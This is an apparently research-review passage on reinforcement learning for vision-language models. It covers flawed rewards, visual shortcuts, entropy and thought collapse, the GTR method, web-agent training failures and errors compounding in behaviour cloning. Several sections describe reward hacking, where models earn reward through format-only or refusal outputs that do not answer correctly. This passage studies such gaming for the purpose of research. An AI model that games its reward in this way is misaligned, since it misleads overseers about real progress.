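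The problem was milder in a second task, answering questions about charts. The reward checked only the format of the reply, and it rose to 4.7 times its starting value while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its own. The judge's overall scores fell. Accuracy gained 0.17 for each unit of reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 when the reward also checked the answer. Anyone watching the reward curve would have greatly overestimated the model's progress.

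### How fast different algorithms learn a bad goal

The training algorithm also affects how much damage a flawed reward does. Yao and colleagues tested this with a deliberately absurd reward that gives +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with deductions for length. They compared three algorithms, each of which scores a reply against others to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's spread. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other replies, without dividing by the spread. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits.

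GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which reduces the effect of an extreme reward. If one reply in a group of eight produces the +5 sentence and the other seven receive −1, RLOO gives that reply an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it about 2.6.

GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% across the 2B, 4B and 8B models, and RLOO's stayed between 67% and 68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B, slightly below GRPO's range. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when developers don't trust the reward, but at 2B it was the slowest to reach a high reward. Refusing everything maximises this reward, so a low hacking rate after a fixed amount of training may only mean that the model had not learned to refuse as consistently. The comparison did not include PPO.

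### Checks on visual evidence

An obvious fix is to reward the model for using the image. Yao and colleagues tried this with their third reward. They had a model list the objects, people and actions in each training image, about 19 items on average. The reward keeps the answer-aware terms, adds a bonus for mentioning listed items, and subtracts points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference reply.

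This made hacking 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points more common than it was with the answer-aware reward alone. The 2.2-point difference for the 2B model is only about seven replies in a test set of 320, but hacking increased at all four model sizes.

The formula may explain this, because the bonus grows with the square root of the share of items mentioned, so naming a quarter of the list earns half the maximum. A reply can earn those points by listing objects irrelevant to the request. The deduction can also penalise an accurate observation for using a word missing from both lists. Neither term measures whether the reply used the image to reach its conclusion.

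For the chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the word lists with a judgment by Qwen3-VL-235B, which looked at the image and rated each reply as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded in it. They instructed the model not to count a template refusal that merely lists visible objects as grounded. Adding this judgment lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

They conclude that a reliable check helps and an unreliable one hurts. That is plausible, but they used keywords to check safety questions and a model judge to check charts, so the task changed along with the check. The same judge model also measured the final hacking rate, so the trained model could have learned that judge's preferences as well as better visual habits.

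*Perception-R1* (2025) tests the quality of the judge more directly. The model is rewarded for stating correct facts about a geometry diagram, such as the length of a line, and a text-only model checks each reply against a prepared list of facts. With the full method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MathVerse, a test of maths problems with diagrams, rose from 47.4% to 54.3%. When a weaker 7B model checked the replies, the perception reward rose sharply early in training, but the final MathVerse score was 46.1%, below the starting score.

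*Perception-R1* also tested a strong judge, using a 32B vision model directly as the source of the reward, without the prepared facts. The resulting model did better than the untrained one on MathVerse, but no better than the model trained with the fact list on any of the four mathematics tests. The paper again attributes this to reward hacking. Giving the judge specific facts to check makes it less likely to reward a description just because it sounds confident.

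### Frames in the wrong order

A model can also earn reward without using the relevant content of an image or video, which is called a visual shortcut. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) tried to find when such a shortcut forms by training Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO to answer multiple-choice questions about videos.

To test whether the model relied on the video, Xu shuffled the frames of each video and asked the same question again. The test used 640 five-option questions about the order or progress of events, none of which appeared in training. Xu took an unchanged answer as a sign of a shortcut, reasoning that a model that follows the events should change its answer when they appear in the wrong order.

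For roughly the first 16 training steps, the model kept its answer on 75% to 78% of the questions. The figure climbed quickly between steps 16 and 24, then levelled off at about 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve.

Xu then added a grounding penalty, a deduction meant to make the model rely on what it sees:

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here a is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 for the required format, and h is 1 for a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled. The strength of the penalty is set by λ, which is unrelated to the λ in GAE. The table shows the results after each run had levelled off. The last column, calculated by subtraction, is the share of questions the model answered correctly only when the frames were in order.

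| Penalty strength λ | Answer unchanged | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct only in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

At strength 1, the share of unchanged answers rose to about 89% before falling to 67%. At strength 2, it fell earlier but fluctuated more.

The timing of the penalty also seemed to matter. Xu took copies of the unpenalised model from before, during and after the sharp rise and trained each for 50 more steps with a penalty of strength 1. The early copy ended with 60% of its answers unchanged and the middle copy with roughly 74% to 78%, while the late copy stayed between 78% and 88%. Xu concludes that a penalty works best before the model has firmly learned the shortcut.

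### What an unchanged answer means

Xu interprets the fall in accuracy from 82% to 55% as the loss of an inflated part of the score, with the remaining correct answers coming from the video. The numbers fit another reading at least as well. An answer that stays the same after the frames are shuffled can still be correct and carefully reached. If a question asks what a boy does after he picks up a ball, and one frame shows him throwing it, a careful viewer may find the answer whatever order the frames are in. Without the penalty, the model still answered at least 78% of the questions correctly after shuffling, far above the 20% expected from random guessing. It could get these answers either from the text of the questions or from individual frames. Xu did not test the model with the frames removed, which would have helped separate these explanations.

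The penalty can also give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. A correct, well-formatted answer that survives shuffling earns 0 at strength 1 and −1 at strength 2, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. If a correct answer survives with probability q, its expected reward at strength λ is 1 − λq, which exceeds 0.1 only if q is below 0.9 at strength 1 or 0.45 at strength 2. In the unpenalised model, about 95% of the correct answers on the test questions survived. If the training questions behave similarly, wrong answers had the higher expected reward at both strengths when training began.

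As the penalty's strength increased from 0 to 2, the share of questions answered correctly only when the video was in order rose by 13 percentage points, so the model may have learned to make more use of order. But the share answered correctly in either order fell by 40 points. Accuracy was measured on unaltered videos, so the penalised model was worse at answering questions about normal videos, even though the penalty, another proxy, had improved.

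The evidence on timing is also limited, with only one run for each penalised condition. The run penalised from the start still reached 89% unchanged answers before it improved, which weakens the claim that an early penalty prevents the shortcut. Because that run reversed a strong tendency to keep answers with more training, 50 steps may have been too few for the copy penalised late.

Other studies also find that shuffling a video's frames often leaves answers unchanged. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, a general video model, kept over 82% of their original accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. *Moment-Video* (2026) compared shuffling with removing the frames that showed the event in question. Shuffling lowered three models' accuracy by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points, while removing the event lowered it by 7.7 to 15.0 points on a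 smaller set of questions. Removing the event is therefore a more demanding test of whether a model uses the video than shuffling the frames.

Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, compared accuracy with ordered and shuffled frames in 41 combinations of model, training method and test, including models before reward training. Some of their questions came from the same source as Xu's test. In 38 combinations, the 95% interval for the benefit of correct order included zero, but the intervals were typically about ten points wide, so they don't rule out a moderate benefit. One of the three exceptions suggests that reward training doesn't always discourage models from watching the video. After GRPO training on synthetic videos of colliding objects, a 4B model was 12.4 points more accurate with ordered frames than with shuffled ones, an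 advantage it hadn't shown before.

### Tests with the picture removed

Removing the picture seems a cleaner test than shuffling frames. In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematics questions with images, then replaced the test images with plain black or white ones. Average accuracy over six benchmarks fell only from 62.0% to 59.8% for the GRPO-trained model and from 55.8% to 55.4% for the DAPO-trained one. On one benchmark, the DAPO model scored 3.5 points higher with blank images. Gao and colleagues conclude that reward training had turned the models into blind reasoners.

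Showing that training caused this would require running the same test on the untrained model and finding that it depends more on images. The closest comparison covers parts of each image instead of blanking it, and the untrained model's score fell from 42.9% to 27.5%. That drop gives some support to the claim that training is the cause, but a partly hidden diagram can mislead a model in ways that a blank image can't.

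A model may score well without images more because of the benchmark's questions than because of any damage from reward training. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested four leading commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six visual benchmarks without showing them any images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a 3B text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat every leading model they compared on the held-out test.

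These tests don't distinguish whether a model uses images when it answers from whether it learned from images during training. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated the two questions in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with GRPO, once with the real diagrams and once with every diagram replaced by a plain grey image. They then tested both models with real diagrams and with grey images.

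| Training images | Accuracy with real test images | Accuracy with grey test images |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Real diagrams | 41.3% | 10.9% |
| Grey pictures | 30.0% | 10.4% |

The 3B model trained on grey pictures gained about half as much as the one trained on real diagrams. The 7B model trained on grey pictures gained 78% as much, so most of the larger model's gain didn't require seeing diagrams during training. Both 3B models still needed the diagrams at test time, so they had not learned to ignore images.

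This conflicts with what Gao and colleagues found on the same set of geometry problems. Their GRPO model scored 40.2% with the diagrams and 37.8% without them. Their model was larger and had trained on a broader set of questions, but neither study shows whether those differences explain the conflicting results.

Blind scores can also mislead when a model starts below chance. After reward training on synthetic videos, the accuracy of Sadhu and Cooper's 8B model without any frames rose from 17.1% to 27.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model may simply have learned to pick an option where it had previously failed to give a usable answer, rather than come to rely more on guesswork.

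The clearest case of a rising score hiding a decline in visual ability is a longer experiment by Ye and colleagues. They trained the 3B model for 400 steps with real diagrams, and this time also adjusted the part that processes images. In two runs, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44% and 45%. They also tested the model on pairs of plots that differed in the position of one named point, counting a pair as correct only if the model read both positions correctly. That score fell from 45.5% before training to about 41% in both runs. The drop is modest, and a shorter run with a 7B model slightly improved the same ability.

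### Rewards and tasks that make the picture necessary

Some remedies change the training objective. Gao and colleagues added one term that rewards the model for changing its output when parts of the image are hidden, and another for keeping its output similar when the image is only slightly noisy. With GRPO, this raised average accuracy on the general benchmarks from 62.0% to 65.2%.

A model can also exploit such a term, because it can make its outputs differ without understanding the image any better. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes training runs that collapsed because the model over-optimized a similar term, particularly when the term had a high weight. Adding a penalty for randomness in the outputs, on both the full and masked images, prevented the collapse. Gao and colleagues include a comparable safeguard.

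Another approach changes the training questions instead of the reward. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used GRPO on questions that models answer poorly without the image. Accuracy improved on new questions of the same kind and on 200 questions from other sources.

Ye and colleagues built an even stricter version from plots of labelled points. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Each plot is paired with another that has the same question. In many pairs, one change to the plot also changes the answer, so the same guess can't be right for both. The training used an ordinary reward, with half given for a correct answer and half for the right format.

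After 100 training steps, a 7B model's accuracy on plots more crowded than any in training had risen from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a 30-step comparison, training with grey pictures produced almost none of the gain that real plots did. Ye and colleagues then kept the same plots and reward but added a caption that gave the model an easier way to answer the question. The model still earned nearly full reward in training, but it improved by 12 points instead of 32 on plots without captions.

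After 30 steps of training only on these plots, the model's accuracy on a broad set of ordinary visual questions was 41.9%, down from 50.9% before this training. A model trained on a mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions scored 51.9% and kept more than 80% of the improvement on the crowded plots.

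## How reward training narrows a model's reasoning and actions

Reward training can narrow what a model does even when the reward is exactly right, because the update favours outputs the model already produces often. Some narrowing is intended, since a model that solves a puzzle in one attempt out of three improves by making the successful attempt its usual one. Narrowing does harm when the model loses alternatives that are needed in other situations, or when its written reasoning settles into a pattern that no longer depends on the images it is given.

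### Two equally good moves

The Points24 hand from earlier, with a 2, a 10 and two aces, can make 24 as (2+10)×(1+1) or 2×(10+1+1), so "(" and "2" are both good opening moves, while "7" is illegal. For simplicity, suppose that either good opening earns a reward of 1 and the illegal one earns 0.

A language model computes a score z_i, called a logit, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

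$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reward training, moves each logit in the direction that raises the average reward r̄. The push on option i is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

| Opening move | Probability | Reward | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(" | 0.6 | 1 | +0.06 |
| "2" | 0.3 | 1 | +0.03 |
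| "7" | 0.1 | 0 | −0.09 |

The average reward is 0.9, so both good openings score 0.1 above it. The model chooses "(" twice as often as the other good opening, so training raises its logit twice as much and its lead grows. The next table shows the effect of these updates in very small steps, treating the three logits as independent.

| Chance of "7" | Chance of "(" | Chance of "2" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
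| 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 79% | 20% | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 0.31 |

Entropy, in the last column, measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when the model always makes the same choice and about 1.10 when three options are equally likely. If training had removed "7" and kept the two good openings at their original 2-to-1 ratio, entropy would have ended at 0.64. Instead it keeps falling, and with endless training all the probability would go to "(". The reward doesn't prevent this, because a model that never plays "2" scores just as well on this hand.

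In practice, chance also affects reward training, because the model learns only from the outputs it samples. If an output has a probability of 0.1%, a group of eight samples has less than a 1% chance of including it. A good but rare answer may therefore never receive the reward that would make it more common.

### How quickly variety falls

The most detailed measurements come from text-only models. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and coding, by default without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

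They also derived a rule for when entropy falls. Under the plain policy gradient with learning rate η, the size of each weight change, one step changes entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log p_i,\ p_i A_i\big)$$

where A_i is the advantage and the covariance is taken over the model's own choices. Entropy falls when likely options tend to be the good ones, as in the card example, where the covariance is about +0.024. It rises when a rare option turns out to be better than the common ones. In one model that they tracked, the covariance stayed positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

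The choice of algorithm affects how much training favours one equally good option over another. Cui and colleagues also cover the natural policy gradient, which changes each logit in proportion to the advantage alone. With that rule, the logits for "(" and "2" would change by the same amount, so their probabilities would keep their 2-to-1 ratio. Entropy would still fall as the probability of "7" approached zero, but the model could still produce the second solution.

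Across their runs, accuracy R followed entropy closely along the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with a and b fitted for each model and dataset. The curve implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when entropy hits zero. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the accuracy of one model family 200 steps later to within about two percentage points.

A close fit doesn't prove that lost entropy caused the plateau, since both curves would also flatten once a model had learned most of what the data could teach it. The attempts to keep entropy high are more informative:

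- A small bonus for entropy did almost nothing, and a large one made entropy explode. A bonus in between held it steady but brought no gain in accuracy.
- A KL penalty towards the starting model also held entropy steady, but accuracy fell.
- A KL penalty on only the few tokens with the highest covariance raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32B model.

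Slowing the few updates that reduced variety the most helped these models, but encouraging variety for its own sake didn't.

Researchers disagree about whether reward training only concentrates a model on solutions it could already find. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence, which is mostly from text-only models. In some studies, the original model catches up with the trained one when each gets many attempts per question, which suggests that training added reliability but no new ability. In another study, the trained model found solutions that the original never produced. To reconcile these findings, Hu, Gu and colleagues propose that reward training can extend a model's abilities if earlier SFT has taught it the basic skills that a solution combines.

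Losing variety may also make a model's confidence less reliable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), another text-only study, found that confidence matched accuracy less closely in models that had lost more entropy.

### Varied reasoning that ignores the input

Games played over many turns produce a more damaging kind of narrowing. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small text-only agents on simple games and an online shop. In a gambling game, the agents at first reasoned in varied ways about which choice might pay more, but later repeated fixed phrases. On the symbolic games, success often rose and then collapsed, usually later with PPO than with GRPO. A drop in the spread of rewards between attempts at the same game was an early warning of collapse. In one PPO run, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and average reward collapsed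 at step 90.

Reasoning also shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. That alone is weak evidence of harm, because the dropped text may have contributed little. Agents trained without written reasoning scored about as well on Sokoban, 20.7% against 21.5% with it, and better on a version with unfamiliar symbols.

Entropy can miss the worst failures altogether. Imagine a model that sees four different boards and, whichever one it sees, picks at random from the same four vague paragraphs. Its entropy for any given board is log 4, or 1.39, although the paragraph reveals nothing about the board. A second model writes one correct and distinct paragraph for each board. Its entropy for a given board is 0, yet its reasoning is entirely tied to what it sees. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate these cases with a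 standard identity:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)$$

X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z|X) measures how varied the reasoning is for one input, and I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. The first model has I(X;Z) = 0 and H(Z|X) = 1.39, while the second has I(X;Z) = 1.39 and H(Z|X) = 0. *RAGEN-2* calls the first model's pattern "template collapse".

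To estimate mutual information during training, the researchers check which prompt in the batch makes each piece of reasoning most probable. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores its input would match the right prompt only 1.6% of the time. The estimate fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, the best version of the measure correlated moderately with success (+0.39), while entropy correlated negatively (−0.11 to −0.14).

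*RAGEN-2* attributes the collapse to prompts where every attempt earns nearly the same reward. The advantages are then close to zero, so only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus drive the update, and neither rewards reasoning that suits the particular input. When the researchers trained separate models on four groups of prompts, sorted by how much rewards varied, both success and input dependence fell steadily from the most variable group to the least. This explanation fits the entropy bonus better than the KL penalty, which pulls the model towards a reference model whose reasoning depends somewhat on its input.

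The remedy they tested is to skip prompts with little variation in reward. Most of their models were text-only, but they also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pictures of two games. Filtering raised its best success rate from 65% to 77% on Sokoban and from 19.5% to 79% on FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice. But it made GRPO 3 points worse on a text version of FrozenLake, and the benefit disappeared when the game was so random that variation in reward mostly reflected luck.

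### Thought collapse in Points24

This account predicts trouble in Points24 because a new model almost never wins. Wei and colleagues found that PPO with a reward for only the final action led to thought collapse. At different stages of different games, their VLM wrote that it should append "10" to the formula and then played "10". In one recorded game, it listed seven different sets of four cards over ten turns, although a hand never changes during a game. After reaching "(10-", it kept trying to play an 8, a 7 or a 2, all illegal, until the program stopped the game.

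The researchers first checked whether the model was too small or the training too short. A 13B model collapsed in the same way as the 7B one, and extending training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps did not restore the reasoning. They concluded that the reward caused the collapse, because it scores only the action and not the much longer text before it.

Their remedy is Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), which trains the model's actions with PPO and its thoughts with corrections from GPT-4o. Success rates on Points24 show what each part contributes:

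| Training on Points24 | Success rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only, the starting point | 3.0% | −15.30 |
| PPO with the action reward | 2.5% | −12.95 |
| Imitating corrected thoughts, no PPO | 11.0% | −2.88 |
| GTR: corrected thoughts and PPO | 17.5% | −2.17 |

The half-point drop in success rate after PPO is too small to count as a decline in skill. The return rose by more than two points without any more wins, so the model had learned to lose fewer points rather than to make 24. PPO helped once the model's thoughts were guided, raising the success rate 6.5 points above what imitation achieved alone. GPT-4o succeeded in 13.5% of games when it played with the same tools it used as GTR's corrector. GTR did better, so the smaller model was doing more than copying its teacher.

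GTR also rewards a valid reply format, discourages repeated text and ends games that the player can no longer win. These changes may account for part of the difference between its results and PPO's.

Collapse depended on the task. It rarely appeared in the three shorter card games, which need at most about five moves. In the household simulator ALFWorld, Wei and colleagues removed the text descriptions of each room, so the agent had to rely on images and a list of its past actions.

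| Task | After SFT | After PPO | After GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumberLine | 59.5% | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| EZPoints | 39.0% | 48.0% | 94.5% |
| Blackjack | 25.5% | 40.1% | 41.3% |
| ALFWorld, images only | 6% | 4% | 17% |

With PPO alone, success and returns in ALFWorld declined during training. The agent succeeded only at the simplest of six kinds of chore, moving an object from one place to another. In a task that involved putting a keychain in a safe, it kept writing that the image offered no useful information and chose "look" on eight of ten turns. In earlier work that included the text descriptions, PPO produced a small gain, from 18% to 22%.

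On EZPoints, GTR nearly doubled PPO's success rate even though collapse was not noticeable. Correcting thoughts therefore teaches the model something useful, such as how to read the cards and plan a formula, even when there is no collapse to prevent. So the improvement on Points24 can't all be evidence that collapse held PPO back.

### How GTR corrects the model

On each turn of Points24, GPT-4o receives the image, the current formula and the agent's thought. It answers four questions. What are the cards? Did the agent read them correctly? Can the agent's planned formula make 24? Does the chosen action fit the plan? It can also call a short program that lists every solution for the four cards. If it finds an error, it rewrites the thought, and training adds a loss for failing to reproduce the new version:

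$$L = L_{\text{PPO}}(s, a) + L_{\text{SFT}}(s, \text{corrected thought})$$

Wei and colleagues first tried simpler guidance. They had a VLM score each thought and added that score to the reward. Returns rose somewhat, but the success rate didn't. A low score marks a thought as bad but doesn't provide a better one, and if the model rarely produces good thoughts, training has little to reinforce. A rule-based score had the same weakness.

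As the agent learns, it reaches different situations, so the corrections change too. GTR keeps every correction and samples from the whole collection, following a method called Dataset Aggregation (DAgger). In DAgger, the learner acts, a teacher labels the situations it reached, and the learner then trains on those labels together with all the earlier ones. If GTR discarded its corrections after using them, as PPO does with each batch, the agent would always imitate thoughts about its latest mistakes and could forget how to handle earlier ones.

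### What happens without each part of GTR

Wei and colleagues removed or changed one part of GTR at a time and compared the training curves.

Without DAgger's growing dataset, performance improved early and then progress slowed. This fits the paper's explanation that the agent forgets older corrections as new ones replace them.

One GTR experiment gradually reduced the weight on thought imitation, in the hope that the agent would learn to reason and then explore freely. The agent never improved as much as it did with full GTR, and its reasoning began to lose consistency again. The robot model described earlier did well under a similar schedule, possibly because it writes no reasoning, so the action reward covers everything it produces. In Points24, fading out thought imitation leaves the agent's thoughts unsupervised again.

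The usefulness of corrected reasoning depends on how well the corrector knows the task. When GPT-4o, the corrector, could not call the program that lists solutions, the agent's performance did not improve. The agent could still read the cards to some extent, but its reasoning was illogical and unconnected to its actions. Without tools, GPT-4o itself wins only 2.5% of games, so many of its corrections must not have led to a solution.

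Copying GPT-4o's actions as well as its thoughts also worked poorly. GPT-4o sometimes approved a reply whose action did not match its reasoning. For example, it might endorse playing an 8 when the agent has already used its only 8. The game deducts a point each time the agent makes this move, so PPO can make it less likely if training copies only the thoughts. If training also copies the action, the imitation loss makes the move more likely at the same time. This conflict can arise whenever PPO and behaviour cloning share an update.

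A follow-up, *GTR-Turbo* (2025), replaced the outside teacher with a model made by merging earlier saved versions of the agent. When the agent trained without guidance from this merged teacher, its reasoning clearly collapsed, as measured by GPT-5.2's ratings of accuracy, logic and coherence. With guidance, the agent's success rate exceeded the starting model's rate with 32 attempts at each game. So reward training that includes guidance on reasoning can take a VLM beyond the solutions it could already find by repeated sampling.

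### Milder forms in other vision tasks

Models that answer questions about single images can show related problems without failing at the task. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that overtraining reduced a model's reasoning to a short, fixed template. The model's performance fell little on questions that mainly required looking at the image, but it started to fail on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

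In Sun, Kao and colleagues' *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), the model reads a person's intention and draws a box around the object that would serve it. The usual reward measures only how well the box overlaps the correct one, so, as with Points24, it doesn't depend on whether the reasoning matches the answer. Some models trained this way drew the right box after their reasoning had picked a different object.

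Reward training can also reduce actions that gather information. The model in *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) could zoom in on parts of an image. Its use of zoom rose early in reward training, then fell to almost nothing. Rewarding each zoom kept the model zooming often but did not make the zooms more useful.

### When GRPO helps a web agent

Researchers may be able to check beforehand whether reward training has anything to build on. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on small web tasks, such as clicking through menus and filling in forms. The model received a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. In most runs it was given the page as text, so the main results reflect its language abilities more than its vision.

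After SFT, the model completed 49.1% of episodes across 11 tasks. It was then the starting point for 18 GRPO runs with different settings, none of which improved on that rate by more than chance could explain. The best run reached 52.7%, and the 95% interval for its gain ran from 0 to about 11 points.

They then compared the starting model's performance under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. On the original 11 tasks, greedy decoding succeeded 49% of the time and sampling 32% to 38%. GRPO trains on sampled attempts, so they reasoned that it could do little to improve a model whose greedy outputs were already better than its samples.

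To test this, they picked ten other tasks on which sampling did better than greedy decoding. When asked to draw a line, for example, the model never succeeded with greedy decoding but succeeded in 58% of sampled attempts. The same GRPO method raised greedy success on these ten tasks from 20% to 42%, with an interval of 8 to 40 points for the gain. Five of six runs improved by at least 12 points.

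Narrowing is useful here because training makes an occasional success the model's usual behaviour. The gain may be overstated, because the tasks chosen for poor greedy decoding results may include some that would have improved by chance. Closing the gap between sampling and greedy decoding also can't be the only source of progress, since a model that fails about half its tasks has more to learn. In a small separate test, SFT on expert examples raised the base model's success rate from 50% to 80%, while GRPO added nothing, whichever model it started from.

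### Higher learning rates broke the agent

On the original 11 tasks, the learning rate made the largest difference:

| GRPO setting, text pages | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No GRPO | 49.1% |
| Learning rate 0.000003 | 52.7% |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 33.3% |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 0% |
| Learning rate 0.00002 with a KL penalty | 49.1% |

The failing agents had stopped giving valid commands, in 63% of episodes at the middle rate and 98% at the highest. They weren't exploiting the reward. Their entropy had mostly risen, although some of the collapsed models had settled on a single output. This damage to the model differed from the gradual loss of alternatives in the card example, so a developer watching only for falling entropy could have missed it.

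The KL penalty prevented the damage, but it did not improve the agent's results. The agent trained with it had the same outcomes as the starting model on all 55 test episodes. Its weights had also changed more than those of any other model in the comparison, so the size of the weight change is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes.

Gan and colleagues looked for the damaged parts by restoring some of the original weights. Attention layers pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. In the model trained at the middle rate, restoring either kind of layer raised success on a harder group of tasks from 11% to 37% or 40%. Restoring the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers and had changed the most, raised it only to 14%. Restoring a single group of weights never repaired the model trained at the highest rate.

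The harm was less certain when the 4B agent worked from screenshots. Its success rose from 63.6% to 70.9% at the middle rate and fell to 52.7% at the highest, but either change could have been due to chance. An 8B agent working from screenshots clearly got worse, falling from 63.6% to 45.5% at the middle rate and 38.2% at the highest.

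## What biased demonstrations teach and what reward training inherits

Most of the agents described so far copied demonstrations before reward training began. A set of demonstrations can mislead a model in four ways:

- It can contain wrong actions. A person recording games of Points24 might sometimes play a card that is already in the formula.
- It can leave out situations. A careful driver stays in the lane, so recordings of that driver don't show how to steer back from the verge.
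- It can carry a teacher's style. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on long chains of thought (CoT), meaning long written reasoning. Before this training, the model never wrote "wait" on a mathematics test. Afterwards it wrote the word 249,091 times.
- It can contain a cue that accompanies the right action without being the reason for it. *CIVIL* (2025), a study of robot learning, gives the example of a cup that always stands next to a bowl while a person teaches a robot to make coffee. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

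### Copying errors at the rate they occur

Behaviour cloning pushes a model to match the frequencies in its data. Suppose that in one Points24 position the demonstrator plays the right symbol 90 times and an illegal one 10 times. If the model gives the right symbol a probability of p and the illegal one 1 − p, its loss is

$$L = -0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where it is 0.33. A model that played the right symbol 99% of the time would play better but have a higher loss of 0.47. Training therefore moves the model towards the demonstrator's error rate, not below it.

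A model that always picks its most likely action would avoid this mistake, unless the demonstrator makes it more than half the time, in which case the model would repeat it every time. Reward training, however, samples actions according to their probabilities. With a 10% error rate on each symbol, a twelve-symbol solution has only a 28% chance of containing no error.

### How small errors grow over an episode

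Situations missing from the demonstrations cause harm in a different way. A model's actions affect what it sees next, so one mistake can lead it into a situation the demonstrations don't cover. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length.

Suppose a cloned model departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits. Over T turns it has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of at most ε. After that mistake, the demonstrations may offer no guidance, so in the worst case every remaining turn goes wrong. If a turn costs between 0 and 1, the total expected cost J satisfies

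$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where π is the model's policy and π* is the expert's. The table shows the expected number of mistakes for an error rate of one in a thousand.

| Turns | Model recovers at once | One mistake spoils all later turns | Upper bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

Doubling the episode from 100 to 200 turns doubles the mistakes of a model that recovers and nearly quadruples those of one that can't.

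The growth is worse in some tasks than in others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a gentler bound of uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the model itself reaches and u is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over. In Points24, recovering from an illegal symbol is easy, but a legal symbol that makes 24 unreachable loses the game. The same paper introduced DAgger, which GTR borrows, to lower ε.

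*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can prevent the model's shortfall in total reward from growing quadratically with episode length in the worst case, even if the method can query the expert during training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) add assumptions closer to how developers train large models. They assume that one network chooses the action at every turn, trains with the logarithmic loss shown above, and can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the expert also always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall grows at most linearly with episode length for a given number of demonstrations. Their proof bounds the chance of leaving the expert's path anywhere in an episode, rather than adding up errors turn by turn. In tests with a simulated walker and an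 Atari game, the shortfall as a share of the possible reward did not grow with episode length.

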